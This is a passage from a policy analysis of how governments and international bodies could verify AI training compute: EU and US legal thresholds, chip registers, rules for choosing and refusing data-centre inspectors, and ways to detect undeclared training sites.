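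These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate compute from either their hardware or the model's design, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. That is accurate enough to show that a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is over the threshold. Closer to the threshold, a developer could honestly estimate a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 9.3 × 10^24 and never notify anyone.

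If the AI Office doubts a figure, it can ask for more documents. If those don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. These powers don't extend to visiting data centres. Experts could count a finished model's parameters, but not the tokens of text it was trained on. If the developer of a trillion-parameter model claimed to have used 10 trillion tokens when it had used 50 trillion, the usual estimate of training compute would fall from 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the experts would need the training logs to disprove the claim.

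The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. If each chip drew 1.4 kW, including cooling, a site with 100,000 chips would need 140 MW, so every large training site should exceed the threshold. In the United States, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) has called for data-centre operators to disclose their energy and water needs so that communities can plan for them. A state authority could use such energy figures to find a site that draws far more power than its declared chips require.

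### State laws in the US

California's law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but they don't have to tell the state how many operations they used. A developer that concludes it is under the threshold doesn't have to show anyone the calculation.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims about risks and precautions. They think California still has choices to make well, including which companies the law should cover, and the compute count is part of that choice.

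New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a wider consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such laws use compute mainly to determine who has to comply.

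Under a 2023 executive order, the federal government required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. These reports could have become a register of the country's AI compute, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress, none of which has become law. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

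The FRONTIER Act is the frontier-oversight core of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the longer draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so a state such as California could still demand compute figures of its own.

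The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, relies on private auditors. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers would have to register only their names, addresses, owners and contacts, not their chips or compute.

This version would give auditors good access. A large developer would have to hire an independent auditor once a year and provide the records, staff and systems the auditor reasonably needs. The developer could not make payment depend on the result. The very largest developers would also need a government-licensed organisation to assess them at least every six months. The organisation would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first.

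An auditor with that much access could probably work out the training compute from the logs, but the bill only requires auditors to check safety practices. The audits would also begin only after a developer had qualified as large, which depends partly on the developer's own count of its compute. A developer that wrongly put its largest model below 10^26 might therefore not have to hire an auditor, and the error could go unnoticed.

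The bill's second test is easier to check. To count as large, a developer must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years. If a company's accounts showed several billion dollars of such spending but it claimed never to have trained a model above 10^26, the regulator would have good reason to ask for its calculation.

The July version lets the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The regulator would have to consider algorithmic improvements when reviewing the threshold, but these are the main reason to lower it. If dangerous models became possible below 10^26 operations, the regulator would need a new law to cover them. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe her version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

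Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the model, as under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues don't mention any check of developers' compute figures. But a regulator that can withhold approval is in a strong position to ask for training logs, because the developer loses money while it waits.

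The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to requiring someone to check the compute figure. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, and CAISI would have to measure it to enforce a limit. The evaluators would already be inside the companies, but auditing a data centre's logs requires different skills from testing a model.

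The outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect after 18 months. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a developer would need only about a fifteenth as much compute by then to reach the same ability.

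### Public inspectors or private auditors?

An AI authority would start with far fewer operators to check than nuclear authorities have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with roughly five leading developers, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors could. It also warns that requiring government review will be effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with new models.

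For now, the federal government relies on companies' promises. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the agreement as nonbinding. Each company hires its own auditors, whose stated task is model safety.

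The Treasury has shown interest in a self-regulator for the AI industry like FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. FINRA answers to a government regulator, and an AI version might attract specialists with higher pay than a government office could offer. But it would be an odd choice for keeping compute accounts, because the IAEA tells states in its handbook to keep their nuclear authority independent of plant operators, and the companies being supervised would pay for this body and might help run it.

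CAISI has a similar but milder problem. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. The department also licenses exports of advanced chips, so it already has some of the information a compute register would need. One solution would be for the export-control officials to keep the register and for an agency with no duty to promote the industry to check it.

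### China

China regulates AI services more than the training behind them. Under rules from 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This duty applies regardless of how much compute the company used to train the model. A draft Chinese AI law included a compute threshold, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), but a draft is not legally binding.

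### A register of chips

All the laws and bills above start from a training run, whereas nuclear accounts start from a stock of material. Belfield suggests starting with the chips. Each advanced AI chip would have a unique identity, and its makers and owners would report every transfer from the factory to the data centre, and eventually its destruction. He thinks a basic register could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The register would leave out almost all other electronics, because only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip.

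The register would also show the last recorded holder of a missing chip, who would be responsible for it. Auditors would visit sites to check a random selection of entries.

Without a register, governments depend on the seller's figures. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through a customer called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. According to Hashim and colleagues, he had earlier said he "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, which Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed. A public register would have given Congress a list to compare with his count, though it would not have prevented a diversion.

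Inspectors could also compare a country's chip register with its trading partners' export reports, so that they don't rely on one government's honesty. The IAEA already compares two states' reports on the same shipment of nuclear material. Suppose an exporting country reports that it shipped 100,000 chips to a country whose register lists 92,000. The 8,000 missing chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 36 days at 40% utilisation. Because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, inspectors could check even the American register against figures from outside the country. This would work less well for China's domestically made chips, which may never cross a border.

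### Belfield's international agency

Belfield wants national regulators to do most of the oversight and an International AI Agency to monitor those regulators. Data-centre owners would send auditors detailed but anonymised reports on how they used their chips. Auditors could also send random chips a cryptographic puzzle. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run, though the auditor wouldn't learn what it was computing.

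The international agency would develop in stages. National AI safety institutes would first test models, share their results and agree on common methods. The new agency would then check whether companies had published what they had promised to, and compare those publications with national rules and independent tests. Remote monitoring of chips would follow. Finally, inspectors would visit data centres and examine randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment.

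Belfield contrasts his plan with an earlier proposal for an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, much as the international aviation body assesses how well countries oversee their airlines. The agency he proposes would look at individual companies and computing clusters. Similarly, the IAEA makes full use of a state's accounts but still sends inspectors to the plants.

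However, IAEA safeguards only check whether nuclear material has gone into weapons, while Belfield's agency would also set safety and security standards and judge whether companies met them. Governments would have more to disagree about, and an accurate compute account would be only a small part of the basis for the agency's verdict.

Belfield would also reverse the order the IAEA followed, building the national systems first and treating international inspection as a long-term goal. The IAEA carried out inspections for more than a decade before INFCIRC/153 required states to run their own accounting systems. Starting with national systems is easier because governments can pass laws without waiting for a treaty. But until inspections began, the agency would mostly be comparing documents from companies and governments, and it would miss false figures if the documents agreed.

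To encourage countries to join, Belfield would allow exports of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. This could persuade a country that buys its chips abroad to keep good accounts. It would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China. It would then face the Soviet objection to Euratom, that a group of allies was inspecting itself.

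### The state as an interested bookkeeper

A government may not want to find that an important AI company has broken a rule, because it may own the company or be its customer. China owns China Telecom, which trains its own large models. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work. That is little money for the largest developers, but armed forces that come to rely on a model won't want a regulator to withdraw it.

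Developers can also influence the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress, which he considered much weaker than FRONTIER. Legislators need technical advice, and developers can provide much of it, but companies are unlikely to recommend an expensive check that they would have to undergo.

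Governments do not always protect their suppliers. The Pentagon keeps staff inside contractors' factories to watch weapons being made, because it will have to use the weapons. Lawmakers may also have reasons to look closely. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, lawmakers promised investigations into AI chips, data centres and the White House's ties to industry, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If an opposition party can subpoena a state authority's records, the authority will find it harder to be lenient with a favoured company.

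These domestic checks are much less useful to foreign governments. If an international agreement limited training compute, both the ruling party and the opposition might prefer to keep a violation secret from rival countries. The government could keep an accurate account for itself and send a false one abroad.

The IAEA assumes that the state may be cheating and takes its own measurements. An AI inspectorate could similarly pick 300 serial numbers from the state's register, find those chips and test them, without having to trust the officials who compiled the register.

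An international inspectorate would have more trouble if the state and a developer agreed on a false log of what the chips did, because nobody can recount the operations afterwards.

An international agency could therefore leave the chip register largely to the state, provided it tested samples and compared the totals with exporters' figures. To check the operating records, it would need its own equipment, such as network taps, in place while the chips were running. It should also be slower than the IAEA to reduce inspections when a state keeps good accounts, because it could not go back and check a month it had missed.

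## How could data-centre inspectors be chosen and refused?

A data-centre inspector could work for the host country's government, a rival government, or an international body. Who employs the inspectors largely determines who can refuse them. A company usually has no say over which official its own government sends. States can refuse IAEA inspectors without giving a reason, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union could refuse most of each other's missile inspectors only on a few listed grounds.

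### Who inspected under past treaties

In April 2026, about 60 arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days analysing treaty data from the Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. One team, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, published its results in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that June. The team used a dataset of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties dating from 1959 to 2015, which is listed separately in the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. A mechanism is one arrangement for checking compliance, so a treaty can contain several.

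The team sorted the mechanisms by whether states inspect each other, the treaty creates a new organisation to inspect, or the parties call in an existing one. A second team, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used the same data, and its figures give these counts:

| Who inspects | Treaties between two parties | Treaties with more parties |
|---|---|---|
| The states themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
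| An institution, new or existing | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to practicality. Two governments can organise mutual inspections, but hundreds of such arrangements would be hard to coordinate, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. They conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate. The table supports this only moderately, because states still inspect each other in just over half of the multilateral mechanisms.

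The team also found that institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. The post doesn't give the counts behind this ratio. There are 21 institutional mechanisms and 78 others, so the ratio could come from remote monitoring in 7 of the 21 and 3 of the 78. One more case among the 78 would reduce it to 6.5.

Rival states needed shared cameras less because they had satellites. In the data, all ten clauses that forbid interfering with the other side's satellites and similar means of monitoring are in bilateral treaties, and so are all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would like an AI treaty with many members to include such protection too, because governments would probably still monitor some power use and chip shipments themselves.

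Their proposed AI inspectorate would be structured like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors. It would mainly monitor remotely, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when a state asked or the data looked wrong. An unexplained jump in computing could trigger a visit automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another. The team argues that governments have tended not to demand inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally.

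### What the count leaves out

A count of verification mechanisms shows who inspects once governments have agreed to inspection, but not how often they agree. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) looked at 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. By its count, governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

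The count also gives equal weight to a mechanism that nobody used and one that kept hundreds of people busy. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States carried out 851 inspections in 13 years. The Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540, according to the US government's International Information Programs. Thirty American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

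The count also doesn't measure how thorough the inspections were. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether a state could delay or reject an inspection. The three highest scores, between 54 and 59, all went to treaties between Washington and Moscow. Multilateral treaties had weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. The paper attributes this to the two superpowers having equal reason and equal ability to demand inspections of each other. The exact scores depend on the paper's choice of weights, but they suggest that international bodies don't always inspect more strictly than rival states do.

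An agreement between only the United States and China would resemble the missile treaties, because each country has specialists to send and a strong reason to look for cheating. But a rival's inspector would be a greater risk to secrets in a data centre than at a missile base. An inspector who reads training logs learns how a company builds its models, whereas a missile inspector could do much of the job with a tape measure. Most members of an agreement among dozens of countries would have few specialists of their own, so a shared staff would make more sense.

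Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with governments overseeing their own laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate for later. The missile treaties also started with an easier case. Baker points out that the two superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before accepting inspection of the more important long-range ones.

### Refusal rules in other treaties

The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets a state reject an inspector without giving a reason, as an IAEA agreement does. Unlike the IAEA's rules, the annex bars the state from removing anyone from an inspection team once the OPCW has notified it of the inspection.

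This bar protects a particular team but not the whole pool, because the state could have refused the same people a month earlier. The convention therefore also requires each state to accept enough inspectors to allow for rotation and for some being unavailable. If refusing inspectors leaves too few or "otherwise hampers" the organisation's work, its Director-General must refer the matter to a council of member states. This test is broader than the IAEA's, under which the Director General refers repeated refusals that would impede inspections.

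START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, limited refusals much more tightly. Its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* let each side list up to 400 of its own citizens as inspectors. The other side could object only to people it had convicted or expelled, or who faced criminal charges on its territory.

| | IAEA comprehensive agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention | START I inspectors |
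|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for refusal | None needed | None needed | Criminal charge, conviction or earlier expulsion |
| Time to answer | 30 days | 30 days | 20 days |
| Silence | No designation | Acceptance | The state had to answer either way |
| Later objection | At any time | Takes effect after 30 days, and never for an inspection already notified | On the same grounds, or for breaking the inspection rules |

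START I's rule probably worked because each side sent inspectors to the other. If Russia had invented charges against American inspectors, the United States could have done the same to Russian ones. An international agency has no territory of its own, so it cannot retaliate in this way.

The protocol made it easier to refuse monitors, the people who stayed at missile factories to watch the gates. Each side could list up to 300, and the other could object to anyone it found unacceptable. The text includes no reason for the difference, but a foreigner who lives beside a factory for months has more chance to learn its secrets than one who visits for a day.

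Compute inspectors may have more in common with the monitors, since they or their equipment have to be present while the chips run. A government could reasonably ask for the looser rule for people who work inside its data centres all year, but losing those inspectors would do the most damage.

Inspectors could do some of their work at the perimeter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides watch everything that enters and leaves a data centre, as under START, so that nobody can smuggle chips out. It rates this as highly feasible within two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough. Inside the building, inspectors would more likely install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, than use the operator's. A state would have less reason to refuse inspectors who did only this monitoring, because they would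 not need to see training logs.

### Inspectors in a draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and monitor those above 10^22.

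American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve every monitored run in writing before training could start, and either side could demand changes. They would check that the code used only permitted methods, but could not take away data or storage devices. Their power to block a run would go far beyond the powers of IAEA inspectors, who cannot halt any work at a plant.

It would also take a lot of staff. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 Nvidia H100s, but 100,000 of them could finish it in under two minutes, much less time than the inspectors would need to read the code.

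The draft's article on training has no procedure for choosing these inspectors or refusing them. There is one for challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites:

1. A council, initially just the United States and China, approves the inspection by consensus.
2. The country where the site stands has to give access within 24 hours.
3. Both the inspected country and the one that asked for the inspection approve the members of the team, and the coalition's technical body helps keep lists of approved people.
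4. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

Requiring both sides to approve the team gives the inspected country more control than paragraph 9 gives a state under IAEA safeguards. If a country never approved anyone for the list, there would be no inspectors to use the 24-hour access. Either of the two council members could also block an inspection of its own territory at the first step, without having to withhold approval of inspectors. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own verification with their intelligence agencies. The technical body would give them everything it learned.

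Foreign inspectors might get less physical access to sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring instead. The paper acknowledges that countries may see such differences as unfair. The two powers would also place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. They would interview researchers too, and the researchers' home government could have someone in the room.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a very different rule for its own challenge inspections. Part X of its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* bars citizens of both the accusing and the accused country from the team. In a dispute between the United States and China, this would exclude every American and Chinese inspector, probably including most people with experience of very large training runs. The convention's rule makes the findings more credible than the draft's would, but it also makes inspectors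 with the necessary expertise harder to find.

### Rules for an AI inspectorate

An AI agreement could combine parts of these procedures but would need to make them faster. Under the Additional Protocol, a state has three months to object to an inspector. A 90-day training run could start and finish in that time.

If a state doesn't reply to the agency's list of proposed inspectors within a set period, perhaps two weeks, it should be treated as having accepted them. The period should run from the day the agency sends the list. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 30-day period for refusing inspectors begins only when the state acknowledges receipt, which it is supposed to do immediately. The agency could also send its whole list before the agreement takes effect, so that the first inspection doesn't have to wait for replies.

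A cap on refusals would have to apply to each skill separately. If a state could refuse six of an agency's 60 inspectors, it might use all six refusals on people who can read training logs. A safer rule would let the state refuse one in ten of the log readers without giving a reason, and require one of a few listed grounds for any further refusal. Those grounds could include a criminal conviction, as under START I, or recent work for a competitor.

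If a government can refuse an inspector only on listed grounds, it may know from a secret source that an inspector is a spy but be unable to prove it without exposing the source. A small panel could hear the evidence in private while the inspector stayed away for up to two weeks. If the panel could not decide by then, the agency could send someone else without counting the refusal against the government's cap on refusals.

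The agency would also need a standing pool of inspectors whom the state has already accepted. If a site needs four log readers at a time and a third of the pool is usually on leave or busy elsewhere, a pool of six is just enough, and a single refusal would leave the agency short. With a pool of nine, the state could refuse three and the agency would still have enough. Spare specialists are expensive, but without them every refusal would delay an inspection.

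Both sides need deadlines for replacing a refused inspector. The agency might have two days to name a successor and the state a week to answer. The refused inspector would stay in post until then, unless the state alleges serious misconduct. As a precedent, the Chemical Weapons Convention delays the effect of an objection by 30 days. A refusal should bar the inspector only from visits, not from studying records that the agency lawfully holds at its headquarters.

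### A state that refuses every log reader

Suppose an agency has 60 inspectors who can count and test chips, and only 12 of them can also read training logs. If a state with a data centre of 100,000 chips refuses those 12 before the agency announces its next inspection, none of the remaining 48 can read the training logs.

The other 48 can still pick 300 chips at random, test them and report that nothing is missing. But a secret training run of 10^25 FLOP would take only about 6.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, or 3.2% of the 216 million the site provides in 90 days. The operator could record those hours as work for customers, and nobody on the team would know enough to question the entry.

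| Rule | Can the state refuse all 12? | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA comprehensive agreement | Yes | Propose others and go to the Board, where the state can argue that inspections are continuing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Go to the council on the ground that the refusals hamper its work, even though 48 inspectors remain |
| START I inspectors | Only those with a criminal charge, a conviction or an earlier expulsion | Send the rest |
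| One in ten per skill | Only one without a listed reason | Send the other 11 |

Under either of the first two rules, the agency would probably win a dispute over refused inspectors too late. If replacements needed six months of training, as new IAEA inspectors do, two 90-day runs could finish before they arrived. Requiring the operator to preserve its logs, with the digital fingerprints described earlier, would let a specialist check them afterwards but would not stop the runs.

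Scher and colleagues propose that if the technical body decides its methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off and inspectors must verify that they stay off. If this rule applied here, the state would lose 2.4 million chip-hours for every day it refused to accept a log reader, which would give it a good reason to accept one quickly. The shutdown would also hurt the data centre's ordinary customers, and a biased agency could misuse the rule. An agreement could limit both problems by requiring the operator to switch off only the chips that the missing specialists were due to check, and by letting the state appeal within days.

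### Inspectors from a company's own government

A state accepts inspectors by agreeing to a treaty, but a company has to obey the law of the country where it operates, so the government there can make admitting inspectors a condition of doing business. Scher and colleagues give two American examples. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspection staff are on site.

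A company that distrusts one of these officials can complain to the agency or possibly go to court, but the agency ordinarily decides whom to send. The company's main protection is the rules on conflicts of interest. For AI inspectors, these would have to cover shares in developers, previous jobs and offers of future ones. An inspector who still owned shares in a former employer might be too lenient with it or too hard on its competitors.

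Strict conflict-of-interest rules could easily leave the agency with no inspectors to send. For example, the agency might have 20 inspectors who can read logs, four from each of the five leading developers. If it bars them from inspecting their former employer, 16 remain for each company. If it also bars them from inspecting their former employer's competitors, because those companies fear their secrets will leak, none remain. The agency would do better to enforce only the first bar and protect competitors' secrets with a duty of secrecy backed by criminal penalties.

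The chemical weapons rules forbid inspectors to do business for personal profit in the inspected state, but they would not prevent someone from inspecting a developer and joining it a few months later. A waiting period of a year or two would make that harder, though it would also deter some good candidates.

International inspection could give companies some of the influence over the choice of inspectors that they lack at home. A developer that disliked a particular foreign inspector could ask its government to object. A cap on refusals would also limit this influence, because a government allowed only a few would be less willing to use them as favours to companies.

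### Pay and recruitment

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, roughly 4 to 38 times as much. They give no source for either range, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But nuclear and chemical inspectors come from fields with fewer well-paid private jobs, and AI companies would probably want to hire any inspector skilled enough to catch them cheating.

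An inspectorate could afford to pay competitive salaries to a small number of specialists. Fifty log readers would cost $25 million a year at $500,000 each, or $150 million at $3 million each. For comparison, the IAEA has budgeted €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026. Paying log readers several times as much as the colleagues who count chips could cause resentment, but that would be less harmful than losing log readers every year.

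Most staff would not need such rare skills. People who watch gates, test chips or maintain cameras could come from ordinary data-centre and security jobs. Belfield would limit inspections to the largest computing clusters, which would also reduce the number of specialists needed.

Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, although far fewer, probably hundreds, are critical to building the most advanced models. Fifty inspectors reading logs would equal 1% of those 5,000. An inspector may be able to recognise a false log without being one of the few people who could lead the training of a new model, just as an accountant can find fraud at a bank without knowing how to run one.

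The inspectorate would also have to keep its inspectors' knowledge current. The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years in the job, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already causes it to lose expertise. An AI agency with the same limit and a steady staff of 50 log readers would have to replace about seven every year. But they also note that AI abilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an engineer who left industry seven years ago might no longer recognise a modern training run. Regular retraining would help, as would hiring some specialists for two or three years at a time. These specialists would know current methods, but many would expect to return to the companies they had been inspecting.

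## Could inspectors find undeclared training sites?

Checking every chip and log in a declared data centre would not reveal one that the state had left off its list. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq before 1991 and responded with the Additional Protocol. No similar protocol exists for AI compute, but one might require declarations of chip production, chip sales and data-centre construction. It might also let inspectors visit suspicious sites at short notice and use satellite images, electricity records and reports from whistleblowers.

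*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. The proposals focus more on chips already under inspection than on hidden ones. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models come to need less compute.

### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for data centres. More than 80% of the electricity that data centres use goes to work other than AI, so inspectors would waste much of their time on buildings without AI chips. A state that already has 5,000 chips could also hide them fairly easily.

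Making advanced chips in secret is much harder. Fewer than 20 factories produce them, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. Each of these companies could declare what it made and who bought it, and inspectors could compare the declarations. Suppose each AI chip needs six stacks of memory, and a packaging plant receives 600,000 stacks but its operator declares only 90,000 chips. The operator would have to account for the other 60,000 stacks, which are enough for 10,000 more chips.

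Baker and colleagues, like Belfield, would track chips from manufacture to destruction and have inspectors check a random sample. Newer chips could also help prove where they are. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 km away. This could show that a chip was still in the right part of the world, but not in the right building. The method also relies on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could send the reply from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart thought sufficiently secure chips were at least two years away.

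Declarations of data-centre construction would let inspectors compare a building with its plans and look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. But the declarations would not reveal chips in a warehouse that nobody had declared as a data centre. Chip tracking could also miss these chips, because smugglers may divert them in transit, and from a distance a missing AI chip looks much like other computer equipment.

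### Chips sold before any register

A register started today would also have to account for millions of chips already in use. By January 2026, the world's AI chips had as much computing power as 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Even this total was an estimate based on financial reports and analysts' figures.

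Koopmanschap and Barten use a higher total of 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Chinese owners held another 1.1 million. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners, for whom Epoch AI has no complete breakdown. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of these, which would leave about a million untraced.

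They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, because a million chips at 40% utilisation could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. But the chips would also need as much electricity as a large city, so nobody could easily run them all in one place unnoticed.

The first step under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be to collect several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. These would identify most first buyers, but not everyone who bought a chip second-hand. As companies buy new chips, the old ones will make up a smaller share of the world's compute, but they could remain a concern for years as training methods improve.

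### What satellites can see

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how much this helps inspectors find data centres of different sizes. The last column of the table assumes H100-class chips at 40% utilisation.

| Chips | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
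|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for such a small building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | About 8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. In the one test they cite, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have sharper images and other sources. But the operators in the test were not hiding their data centres, and a concealed one could be harder to find.

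Satellites are most useful for finding sites that could train a very large model quickly. A site with 3,000 chips could reach the EU threshold in about three months, but it would probably look like an ordinary commercial building. For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement. They point out that an unusual hiding place may require specialist builders, whose staff could report it.

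### Training spread over many sites

Companies normally put the chips that train a model in one place, because the chips have to exchange results after every batch of data. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their changes only occasionally. Scher and Thiergart give the example of replacing one data centre of 100,000 chips with 20 data centres of 5,000. If this made training 30% more expensive, a government determined to cheat could easily afford it.

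Each of the 20 sites would use about 6 MW, too little for satellites to detect reliably. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, points out in the *Summary* of its paper that watching only large data centres would give cheaters a reason to use small ones. Ansari compares splitting training across small sites to splitting up bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. He thinks inspectors could, within a decade, lose the ability to detect the largest training runs if distributed training continues to improve. Nobody has yet shown that distributed training can keep up with the most advanced conventional training.

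*The Closing Window* (2026) considers several responses:

- Regulators could limit the memory of clusters that don't have to register. Each site needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model, so this restricts the size of the model.
- They could require smaller clusters to register, which would make monitoring more intrusive.
- Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data between sites, though a skilled cheater might disguise them.
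- Intelligence agencies could look for the operation directly.

### Electricity records and random visits

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considered a site with 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, it would use about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American homes. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average, but most of these use far less at night. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging over 50 kW, only six had nearly constant demand.

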